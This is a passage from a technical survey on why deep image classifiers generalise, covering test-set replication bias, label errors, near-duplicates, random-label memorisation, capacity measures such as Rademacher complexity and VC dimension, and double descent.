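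The ranking of the eight architectures did not change either, but this is weak evidence because their accuracies were too far apart for tuning to reorder them. Trying thirty random settings is also a much milder test than years of researchers building on each other's results.

### Noise in the selection of ImageNetV2

Most of the drop must therefore come from a change of distribution. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates and showed how easily such a change can happen.

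| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original validation images (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so ImageNetV2 should have been slightly easier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained why it was not in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is, and Flickr search results are on average less recognisable than the images that ImageNet's makers had already filtered. A Flickr picture that eight of ten workers select is therefore more likely to have scored high by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same score.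 As a result, matching the scores let harder pictures into ImageNetV2.

Engstrom and colleagues model this by assuming that the true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. With parameters α and β for Flickr and α + 1 and β for ImageNet, and n workers per picture, matching gives a mixture:

n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr distribution

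In their illustration, α and β are both 2. With ten workers, about 29% of the new test set then follows the unfiltered Flickr distribution.

Engstrom and colleagues also showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new images were harder. After correcting for this difference, they estimate that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point average drop remain unexplained. The remainder could come from overfitting or from other differences between the collections.

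The correction also lowers the slope on ImageNet to 1.01 ± 0.09. The slope still doesn't indicate overfitting, but it is no longer strong evidence against it.

CIFAR-10.1 did not use selection frequencies, so this bias cannot explain its drop, whose cause is less clear. In a small test by Recht and colleagues, nine graduate students labelled the hardest images from both CIFAR-10 test sets and did no worse on the new ones. Networks trained to tell the two sets apart were right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

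### Wrong labels

A correct prediction can also count as an error because the label is wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and had five people check each one. They confirmed errors in 0.54% of the CIFAR-10 test set and 5.83% of the ImageNet validation set. These are lower limits, since nobody checked the images the algorithm didn't flag. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes.

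Correcting the labels changes the measured accuracy of strong networks surprisingly little. EVA-02, the best network that Volkov and colleagues tested, went from 91.33% to 91.38% on the images that show at least one valid class. The original label was wrong for 4,150 of these images, and EVA-02 gave a correct new label for about 1,400 of them. Since its accuracy barely changed, it must have repeated the original wrong label on at least about 1,400 others, or a third of the 4,150. The number is higher if EVA-02 also gained on correctly labelled images that show several classes, where any valid class now counts as correct.

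A network is unlikely to guess so many wrong labels by chance. It probably learned them from similar mistakes in the training set, such as a consistent confusion between two species of snake. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce wrong test labels more often than smaller ones, although the ranking of networks on the whole test set held after the labels were corrected.

On CIFAR-10, wrong labels now limit what test error can measure. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the test labels with about 50 human votes per image and found that 0.8% disagreed with the most common vote. The best CIFAR-10 classifier has 99.6% accuracy, or 0.4% error, so its predictions must match at least half of those labels.

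Wrong labels also account for part of the ImageNetV2 drop, despite manual review of the images. Guo ran 66 classifiers on both ImageNet test sets and found that all of them missed the same 3.8% of the original validation images and the same 7.3% of ImageNetV2. This difference adds 3.5 points to every classifier's error. Of the images that all 66 missed, 61% had a wrong label in the original set and 67% in ImageNetV2, so wrong labels explain about 2.6 of the 3.5 points. This effect overlaps with the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found, because people seldom select a picture that does not show the class. The two effects should therefore not be added.

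### Near-duplicates

Some CIFAR-10 test images are almost copies of training images, such as the same photograph with shifted colours. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used a trained network to find the most similar training image for each test image and inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate elsewhere in the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. A ResNet-110 made no mistakes on the 286 images with a training duplicate, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the whole test set.

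Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new images and retrained six architectures. The test error rose by 0.41 points on average, and only two networks, with nearly equal errors, swapped places in the ranking. Recht and colleagues searched more widely and counted about 800 near-duplicates, or 8% of the test set. But a network with 93% accuracy that gets all of these right would score about 92.4% on the other images, so duplicates would explain only about 0.6 points of its 8-point drop. Some ImageNet validation images are also near-duplicates of training images. Removing near-duplicates from several test sets barely changed the results in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019).

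### The part that a capacity measure could predict

Generalisation bounds assume that training and test images come from the same distribution. The bounds limit L(D) minus the training error, so capacity measures should be judged against the original test set, with small corrections for reuse and duplicates.

The VGG network in the first table has a test error of 7.0%, and its generalisation gap is close to that, since most of the CIFAR-10 networks that Recht and colleagues tested fit all their training images. Duplicates add about 0.6 points, and the experiment of Fregonara and colleagues suggests that tuning on the test set adds 0.13. A capacity measure could therefore be expected to predict a gap of somewhat under 8 points. The network's error on CIFAR-10.1 is 15.1%, and most of the other 7 points come from a change of distribution that cannot be detected from the weights or the training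 images. A proof that the network's true error on the original distribution is at most 10% could therefore be valid even though the network misclassifies 15% of CIFAR-10.1.

Among networks that fit every training image, the one with the larger gap on the original test set nearly always has the larger error on CIFAR-10.1, so a measure that ranks their gaps correctly on one test set will rank them about as well on the other. Larger shifts, such as blurred or noisy images, are a harder test of a measure.

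## Training on random labels

A more drastic way to test a capacity measure is to make the generalisation gap much larger while keeping the network the same. Zhang and colleagues did this by replacing the label of every training image with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane". They kept the random labels fixed during training and used the same networks, optimiser and settings as with the true labels. Random labels have no connection to the pictures, so a network can only fit them by memorising them, and its test accuracy cannot be better than chance.

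| Network trained on random CIFAR-10 labels | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100.0 | 9.78 | 90.22 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 100.0 | 10.12 | 89.88 |
| Alexnet | 99.82 | 9.86 | 89.96 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 10.48 | 89.52 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 99.34 | 10.61 | 88.73 |

The generalisation gaps of these networks ranged from 14 to 49 points with true labels but were all about 90 points with random labels, so convolutional networks no longer had an advantage.

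Zhang and colleagues also tried other ways of damaging the data:

- **Partly corrupted labels.** Each label has a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, and test error rose steadily towards 90%.
- **Shuffled pixels.** The same random rearrangement of pixels applies to every training and test image.
- **Random pixels.** Each image gets its own random rearrangement.
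- **Gaussian noise.** Random numbers with the same mean and variance as the real images replace the pixels.

The networks could still fit the training set in all these cases. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones by only a small constant factor. Training on random pixels or noise began to converge sooner than training on random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same class do, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

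### Random labels on ImageNet and with regularisers

On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the 1.28 million random labels, each drawn from 1,000 classes. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing. Zhang and colleagues did not tune the hyperparameters for the random labels, and they think some tuning might raise the training accuracy to 100%.

Regularisers did not prevent memorisation either. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 87.81% of the random labels with weight decay, and 91.18% with both weight decay and dropout. The paper reports no ImageNet run that combined random labels with data augmentation, the regulariser that helped most with true labels. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network reached 99.93% training accuracy on random labels with random cropping, and 99.28% with flips and rotations, although it needed more epochs. Only Alexnet with weight decay failed to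 converge on random labels.

### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, so the experiment comes close to measuring it directly. Take n images x₁, …, xₙ and a class H of functions that answer +1 or −1. Draw a random label σᵢ for each image, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The empirical Rademacher complexity is

R(H) = average over σ of [ maximum over h in H of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

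Random-label training pushes this to its largest possible value:

1. The product σᵢ h(xᵢ) is 1 if the function's answer matches the random label and −1 if it does not. A function that gets a share e of the random labels wrong therefore scores (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e.
2. The maximum belongs to the function with the smallest e. Training finds a function with e close to 0, and the best function in the class is at least as good.
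3. The definition averages over all random labellings, while an experiment uses only one. But flipping one label changes the maximum by at most 2/n, so a single labelling almost always gives a value close to the average.
4. With e ≈ 0, R(H) ≈ 1.

This argument assumes two classes, and CIFAR-10 has ten. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the paper's 2021 republication, therefore also applies the definition to the network's mistakes, counting 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A function class that can fit any labels can produce any pattern of mistakes, so this version reaches its maximum too, which is 1/2.

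The corresponding generalisation bound for two classes, as given by Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every h in H:

true error ≤ training error + R(H) + 3 · √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 50,000 images and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.018. With R(H) = 1 and zero training error, the bound is 101.8%, which is vacuous. The bound would fall below the 50% error of random guessing only if R(H) were under 0.48. In that case, even the best-fitting function in the class would get at least 26% of random two-way labels wrong, on average.

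### VC dimension and the 2n + d theorem

No experiment can measure the VC dimension directly, because the CIFAR-10 training set alone has 2^50,000 two-way labellings to try. Training on random labels can give a lower limit. If a class of models fits a random two-way labelling of n training images more than half the time, it can fit more than half of all their labellings. Sauer's lemma, a standard counting result, then implies that the VC dimension is at least n/2, or 25,000 for CIFAR-10. That is already too large for a useful uniform bound from 50,000 images.

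Zhang and colleagues also proved that a fairly small network can fit every labelling. For any n distinct points in d dimensions, there is a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that outputs any n chosen values at those points. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The network computes

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(a·x − bⱼ, 0)

where the sum runs over n hidden units. The vector a has d weights, and there are n thresholds bⱼ and n output weights wⱼ. The proof has three steps:

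1. Choose a direction a so that the projections a·x of the n points are all different, and number the points from the smallest projection to the largest.
2. Place the thresholds so that b₁ lies below the first projection, b₂ between the first and the second, and so on. The first point then activates only the first unit, the second point only the first two, and the last point all n.
3. Solve for the output weights one at a time. The first point fixes w₁. The second point involves only w₁ and w₂, so it fixes w₂, and so on to wₙ.

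For example, suppose three points have projections 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the desired outputs are 1, −1 and 1. The first point gives 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second gives 1.5 · 2 + 0.5w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −8. The third gives w₃ = 16.

For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, each with 3,072 colour values, 2n + d is 103,072, a sixteenth of the number of weights in the small Inception network. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them or that the resulting function would do well on new images. In the example, the weights already grow quickly with only three points, and projections that lie very close together would make them much larger.

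### Uniform stability

Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm, not of the class of functions. An algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every possible training set, replacing any single example changes the loss on any labelled image by at most β. The expected generalisation gap is then at most β.

Networks that fit random labels have the worst possible value of β. Suppose two training sets are identical except that one image has the random label "dog" in the first and "truck" in the second. A network that fits both sets predicts "dog" for this image after training on the first and "truck" after training on the second. Its error on the pair (image, "dog") therefore changes from 0 to 1, so β = 1.

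Some weaker definitions of stability take the data into account. According to Zhang and colleagues, the weakest is equivalent to bounding the generalisation gap itself and has been difficult to use.

### Which explanations the test rules out

The 2021 republication derives a general criterion from the experiment. A measure that takes the same value for true and random labels cannot explain why the network generalises only when trained on the true ones.

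If a bound on the generalisation gap depends only on the architecture, the training settings, the images and their number, it takes the same value for the Inception network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels. To hold for the network trained on random labels, the bound must be about 90 points or more, which makes it useless for the network trained on true labels, whose gap is 14 points. Bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability all fail in this way.

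The part of the class that training can reach, called the effective capacity, is also large. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if this part were simple, training error on random labels would be high, but that error is close to zero. This counts against the possible defence that the whole class is irrelevant because training reaches only a small part of it.

The criterion does not rule out measures that depend on the labels or the trained weights. For example, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that a network's inner layers have low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. Weight norms, margins and compressed size can also differ between networks trained on true and random labels.

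A measure that differs between true and random labels does not necessarily predict generalisation gaps well. The number of epochs needed to fit the training set differs in this way, for example, but that does not make it a good predictor of whether Inception or AlexNet will have the smaller gap.

Label noise creates a further problem, even for measures that depend on the data. If a share q of both the training and test labels is wrong at random, even the best classifier has a test error of q. A network with zero training error then has a gap of at least q, however many training images there are, and no valid bound on the gap can be smaller. This matters little for CIFAR-10, where Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in only 0.54% of the test labels, but more for ImageNet.

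### Patterns before noise

Networks can memorise a whole training set with random labels, so they might also memorise one with true labels. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) reports several signs that they do not, or at least not in the same way.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* trained a fully connected network for one epoch from 100 random initialisations and recorded which examples it classified correctly. With real data, the network got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random data, all the examples were about equally hard. Real examples seem to be easy when they fit patterns that the network learns early.

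Arpit and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels replaced by random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, and fell as they went on to fit the wrong labels. Dropout made random labels much harder to fit but, with suitable settings, hardly reduced accuracy on real data. They concluded that a notion of capacity that ignores the dataset is unlikely to explain generalisation.

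According to *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024), networks can fit significantly fewer images with random labels than with true ones. Convolutional networks can even fit correctly labelled images that outnumber their weights.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random CIFAR-10 labels, each from different starting weights. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on the test images they disagreed more and more during training, even as they became more confident. Networks trained on true labels mostly agreed on the test images too. So when the labels are random, a network's predictions on new images depend heavily on its starting weights.

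Attri and Guth also measured how many epochs a network needs to reach 95% training accuracy on n images. The results followed the formula a + b/n, where b was around 75,000 in every case and a was about 10 for true labels, 35 for random labels and 29 for random pixels. On the full training set, this gives about 12 epochs for true labels and 36 for random labels, about three times as many.

By the same formula, each image needs fewer repetitions when the training set is larger, even if its label is random. This is surprising, because one random label contains no information about another. Attri and Guth do not know why this happens. Arpit and colleagues found the opposite, that noise takes more epochs to fit as the dataset grows. The two results may be compatible, because Arpit and colleagues used fully connected networks of a fixed size, which probably learn more slowly as they approach the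 limit of what they can store.

### Memorising rare examples

Memorisation can also improve test accuracy. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define how strongly an algorithm memorises the label of a training image as

probability of a correct answer when the image is in the training set − probability of a correct answer when it is left out

An image has a memorisation score of about 0 if the network classifies it correctly after training only on the other images. An image with a random ten-way label scores about 0.9, because the network fits the label when trained on it and otherwise has a one in ten chance of guessing it. The average score over the training set is training accuracy minus accuracy on left-out images, which is almost the same as the generalisation gap. A measure that predicts the gap therefore also predicts how much the network memorises.

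Leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing these images lowered the test accuracy of a ResNet-50 by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6.

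One explanation researchers have tested is that photographs have a long tail of rare cases, such as an unusual view of a bee. If the training set has only one such picture, the network has to memorise it to classify similar test images. Training does not separate rare but useful examples from mislabelled ones, so the network memorises both.

On CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image clearly helped the network classify a particular test image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, reduced test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs. Some of the benefit is an artefact of the dataset, because the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of these showed similar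 objects in different photographs.

Becker and colleagues tested the effect of memorisation by suppressing it. They gave every training image an additional random label and added a second output layer trained to predict it. This layer does not normally affect the rest of the network, so its accuracy measures how much information about individual images the network has kept. In a ViT-B/32 trained on the true ImageNet labels, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly.

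Becker and colleagues treat this accuracy as an estimate of Rademacher complexity. The two differ, though, because the main network trains on true labels and only the added layer fits the random ones. The accuracy therefore depends on the trained weights, and the argument against Rademacher complexity does not apply to it.

They then trained the main network to make the random labels harder to predict. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5% and the generalisation gap narrowed, but test accuracy fell on CIFAR-100. Suppressing memorisation stopped helping when they trained on only a small part of ImageNet. This fits the long-tail explanation, since a small training set has fewer examples of each rare case.

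### Reassessments since 2021

The 2021 republication keeps the paper's main conclusions. It adds a survey of newer work, including tighter bounds and research on how the training algorithm favours some solutions, and says that a full mathematical account remains challenging.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disagrees that generalisation needs rethinking, partly because neural networks are not the only models that can fit noise. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical method, can also fit CIFAR-10 perfectly with some labels altered, and its accuracy on new images falls gradually as more labels are altered. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise, yet it describes simple data well if training penalises the higher powers more strongly.

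Wilson's other argument is that some older bounds pass the randomisation test. One of them replaces the size of the class with a prior P, which gives each function a weight before anyone sees the training data. The weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every function h,

true error ≤ training error + √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) )

A huge class does no harm here if the function that training finds has a large weight. For random labels, however, the penalty has to be large. Describing 50,000 random ten-way labels takes 50,000 · log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits on average, and a function that fits them all contains that information. Whatever the prior, log₂(1/P(h)) is therefore at least 166,000 on average, and a value of 166,000 gives a penalty of about 107 percentage points. This lower limit does not apply to true labels, because the images largely determine them.

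Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations of this type. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a whole class of functions, and theorems connect it to the generalisation gap. The simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that connects it to generalisation independently of that language.

Wilson's bound is a theorem, but it does not fully answer the objection. It holds for any prior chosen in advance, but it is useful only if that prior favours the functions that networks learn from photographs. Researchers can test whether a given prior does so by computing the bound for trained networks.

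## Changing network size, training time and sample size

Besides training the same network on random labels, researchers have kept the original labels and added hidden units, trained for longer, or changed the number of training images. If capacity in the classical sense determined the generalisation gap, a larger network trained on the same images should have a larger gap.

### Adding hidden units after training error reaches zero

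Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They shrank the images to 100 pixels and used no explicit regularisation. With 100 inputs and ten outputs, an MNIST network with H hidden units has 110 · H weights.

On MNIST, a network with 32 hidden units (3,520 weights) fit all 50,000 training images. On both datasets, test error kept falling as the networks grew, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training images, which on MNIST takes 455 units. The gap therefore shrank as the networks grew. The classical account predicts the opposite, because extra units cannot improve a perfect fit and should only add overfitting.

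Larger networks may represent the true labelling better, and this benefit could hide overfitting. To remove the benefit, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a very small network (four hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) on the whole dataset and then changed every label to match that network's output. Any network of at least that size can represent the new labels exactly. Test error still fell as network size increased, even after they randomly changed 5% of the new labels. These checks used only 2,000 training images each.

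Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that something other than network size limits capacity, and suggested the norm of the weights. They drew an analogy with a network without ReLUs, which just multiplies its input by two matrices. The number of hidden units limits the rank of the product, but limiting the size of the matrix entries also controls capacity, however many hidden units there are. The width experiments show that network size does not limit capacity, but they do not establish that the norm of the weights does.

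### The peak at the interpolation threshold

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, studied how test error changes across the whole range of model sizes. They found that it first follows the textbook U shape, falling while the model is too simple for the data and rising once the model starts to fit noise. The rise ends at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit every training example. Beyond it, test error falls again, often below the bottom of the U. They named this pattern double descent.

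A clear example is a network with a fixed random hidden layer, where training only fits the N output weights by least squares. When N is larger than the number of training images n, many solutions fit exactly, and the experiment used the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. On 10,000 MNIST images, test error peaked at N = 10,000, where the classifier was useless, then fell sharply as N grew.

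When the number of features N equals the number of data points n, only one setting of the weights fits the data, and it must fit every irregularity, however large the weights become. With more features, many settings fit, and the smallest norm among them falls. In an illustration with ten data points, going from 40 random features to 4,000 cut this norm from about 695 to 159 and gave a much smoother curve.

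Belkin and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on 4,000 MNIST images. The threshold came at about 50 hidden units, where the number of weights equals the number of images times the number of classes, or 40,000. This seems to conflict with the results of Neyshabur and colleagues, who fitted 50,000 images with 32 units. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition of a fit. Belkin and colleagues used squared loss, which is zero only when each of the ten outputs equals its target value, while zero classification error only requires the correct output to be the largest. The number of weights therefore does not determine the threshold on its own.

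### ResNet-18 at different widths

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, repeated the experiment with modern networks. They varied the width of a ResNet-18 by giving its four groups of layers k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, where k = 64 gives the standard network. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with random crops and flips, but without weight decay or dropout. In some runs, they gave a share of the training images random wrong labels.

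| Dataset | Wrong training labels | Test error peaks as width grows | Test error peaks during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | no (plateau) | no |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | yes | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 10%, 15% and 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% and 20% | yes | yes |

On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, test error levelled off around the interpolation threshold, then kept falling. With wrong labels the plateau became a peak, which grew and moved towards wider networks as the share of wrong labels rose. Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as a stand-in for any labelling that is hard for the network, which would explain the peak on the original CIFAR-100 labels. They also report a peak for a five-layer convolutional network trained on the original CIFAR-10 labels with the Adam optimiser. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double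 Descent* (2024) also found that noise strengthens the peak and that not every combination of network and task has one.

Most of these curves measure error against correct test labels, but a generalisation gap needs training and test labels of the same kind. If a share p of the labels is wrong, a classifier with error e on correct labels has an error of

p + (1 − 10p/9) · e

on labels with the same noise. A perfect classifier has the same error p on training and test images, so its gap is zero.

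As networks get wider, the generalisation gap rises and then falls, while test error falls, rises and falls again. Below the width at which training error reaches zero, training error usually falls faster than test error, so the gap grows. Above that width, training error stays at zero and the gap falls along with test error. Parameter count therefore ranks networks of one family correctly by gap below this threshold, but in reverse order above it.

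### The source of the peak

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network at the threshold has effectively one way to fit the training set, and that forcing it to fit a few wrong labels ruins its other predictions. A larger network can fit the wrong labels and leave its other predictions mostly intact. As evidence, they had five networks of the same size vote on each test image. Voting helped most near the threshold, so many of the errors that networks of that size make differ from one network to the next.

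Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels and reproduced the double descent peak in test error. The peak was no longer pronounced when they instead averaged the predictions of many networks, sampled by adding random noise to the training steps. This average approximates a Bayesian prediction, which weighs all settings of the weights by how well they explain the data. Averaging 32 or more ordinary networks also removed the rise in test error between widths 8 and 10.

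The difference was larger with entirely random labels. At width 14, where the loss peaked, single networks had an average test cross-entropy of 8.66, while the sampled average had 2.30, which is log 10, the loss from giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. Both predictors use the same architecture, so a measure that depends only on architecture gives them the same value. If the layers follow the layout of Nakkiran and colleagues, a network of width 14 has 76,226 weights, whereas multiplying the number of images by the number of classes would put the threshold at 500,000.

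### Training time

Longer training also lets a network fit more images. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of images on which it reaches nearly zero training error, on average. They treat 10% error as nearly zero. It depends on the architecture, the labels, the optimiser and the number of epochs. Their hypothesis has three cases:

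- If the effective complexity is well below n, increasing it lowers test error.
- If it is well above n, increasing it also lowers test error.
- If it is close to n, increasing it may lower test error or raise it.

The hypothesis predicts a peak in test error during the training of a single network, and experiments showed one. With 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the test error of a wide ResNet-18 fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. Networks of medium width, which only just reach zero training error, had a U-shaped test error curve, so stopping early was best for them. The smallest networks kept improving. With 10% wrong labels, the final test error in some runs was lower than the first minimum.

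Training that is too short or badly tuned can also distort comparisons between network sizes. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) trained fully connected networks on 4,000 MNIST images and at first found that test error rose a second time in very wide networks, even when training error was zero. But a network with 5,000 hidden units did well after retraining for 4,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.01, so width alone had not caused the high error.

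Effective model complexity locates the peak better than parameter count does, since it changes with label noise and augmentation. It is still a poor capacity measure, because above the threshold it keeps growing while the gap shrinks, and measuring it there would take more labelled images than the training set contains. The hypothesis is also imprecise, because nobody has defined "well above" or "close to" in advance.

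### Sample size

More training images normally lower test error, but they also push the interpolation threshold towards larger networks. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 subsets with wrong labels. Four times as many images did not improve test error for networks in a certain range of widths, but did for smaller and larger ones. In a German-to-English translation task, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences made some transformers worse. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies the same effect in a linear model with a fixed number of inputs.

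The gap can shrink as the training set grows even though test error does not. Suppose a network fits 10,000 images perfectly and misclassifies 30% of new ones. Trained on 40,000 images, it may still misclassify 30% of new ones but also 10% of its training images, so the gap drops from 30 to 20 points. A bound that falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of training images, could hold for such a gap without implying that the network becomes more accurate. Some norm-based bounds grow with n instead.

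### Larger networks on ImageNet

Belkin and colleagues expected ImageNet networks to lie below the interpolation threshold. They estimated that interpolating about a million images in a thousand classes might take a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks have. Zhang and colleagues' experiments contradict this estimate. Their Inception V3, with only about 24 million weights, fitted nearly all the training images, even with random labels.

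Most practical ImageNet networks do nevertheless stay below the threshold, because augmentation and other regularisers keep them from fitting every image. In that case the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts that test error simply falls with size. The pretrained ResNets distributed with PyTorch, a widely used programming library, follow this pattern:

| Network | Weights (millions) | ImageNet validation accuracy (%) |
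|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 69.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 | 73.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 78.3 |

Accuracy gains shrink quickly as ResNets get deeper. Going from 18 to 34 layers adds 10 million weights and 3.5 points of accuracy, while going from 101 to 152 layers adds 16 million weights and 0.9 points. ResNet-50 gains 2.8 points over ResNet-34 with only 4 million more weights, probably because it uses a different type of layer block. PyTorch does not list training accuracies, so only an upper limit on the generalisation gap is available. It falls from 30.2 points for ResNet-18 to 21.7 for ResNet-152.

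The number of training images probably limits further gains in accuracy more than network size does, since the most accurate networks first trained on much larger datasets.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent has little practical relevance. They note that it generally does not appear when researchers scale up vision transformers, and that suitable regularisation, including early stopping, should remove it. Nakkiran and colleagues agree that the peak in test error often disappears when training stops at the best point, but they found an exception in ResNet-18 on the original CIFAR-100 labels. They also list a peak for a convolutional network trained with weight decay. The practical argument seems right for well-tuned networks on ImageNet, but it does not make parameter count a better predictor,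 because test error falls as those networks grow too.

### Counting effective parameters

Some researchers attribute double descent to the choice of horizontal axis in the plots. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments with decision trees, boosting (which adds trees one after another) and linear regression. In the tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues increased the number of leaves until one tree could fit the data, then averaged more and more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately and found a U-shaped or steadily falling curve every time. The second descent began exactly where the original experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees. By switching earlier, they could move the peak or remove it.

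They replace the raw parameter count with an effective one. All three methods predict with a weighted sum of training labels, f(x) = Σ sᵢ(x) · yᵢ. The effective number of parameters on a set of inputs is

p = n · average over the inputs x of Σ sᵢ(x)²

For example, a method that averages the labels of the five nearest training images gives each label a weight of 1/5. The squares of these weights add up to 1/5, so p is 10,000 with 50,000 training images. Copying the single nearest label gives p = 50,000, so more averaging means fewer effective parameters. In all three experiments, p measured on test inputs stopped increasing at the switch, and test error plotted against it was again U-shaped.

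This is good evidence for trees, boosting and linear regression, but Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) extended the idea by treating each small training step as linear, which turns a network's prediction into a weighted sum of labels plus a term for its starting weights. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10 and reproduced double descent, which coincided with a divergence between the effective parameters on training and test images.

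This connects the idea to a real network trained on photographs, but the network is small, has a single output and uses squared loss. The method needs gradients for every training and test image at every step, which is likely too much computation for very large networks. The effective count on test inputs is also not a capacity measure in the strict sense, because it needs held-out images, though not their labels.

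### A soft preference for simple solutions

Wilson objects more broadly that double descent needs no new theory either, because bounds with a prior already allow a huge class of functions with a soft preference for simple ones. Adding parameters may even strengthen this preference, since flat solutions, whose loss barely changes when the weights move a little, then fill more of the parameter space. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low and got networks competitive with trained ones. These results suggest that much of the preference comes from the architecture rather than the optimiser, to which Nakkiran and colleagues attributed it.

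Wilson measures simplicity with the effective dimensionality,

N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and α is a constant. It roughly counts the directions in which the loss is steep. For ResNet-18s of increasing width on CIFAR-100, it rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell, together with the test loss.

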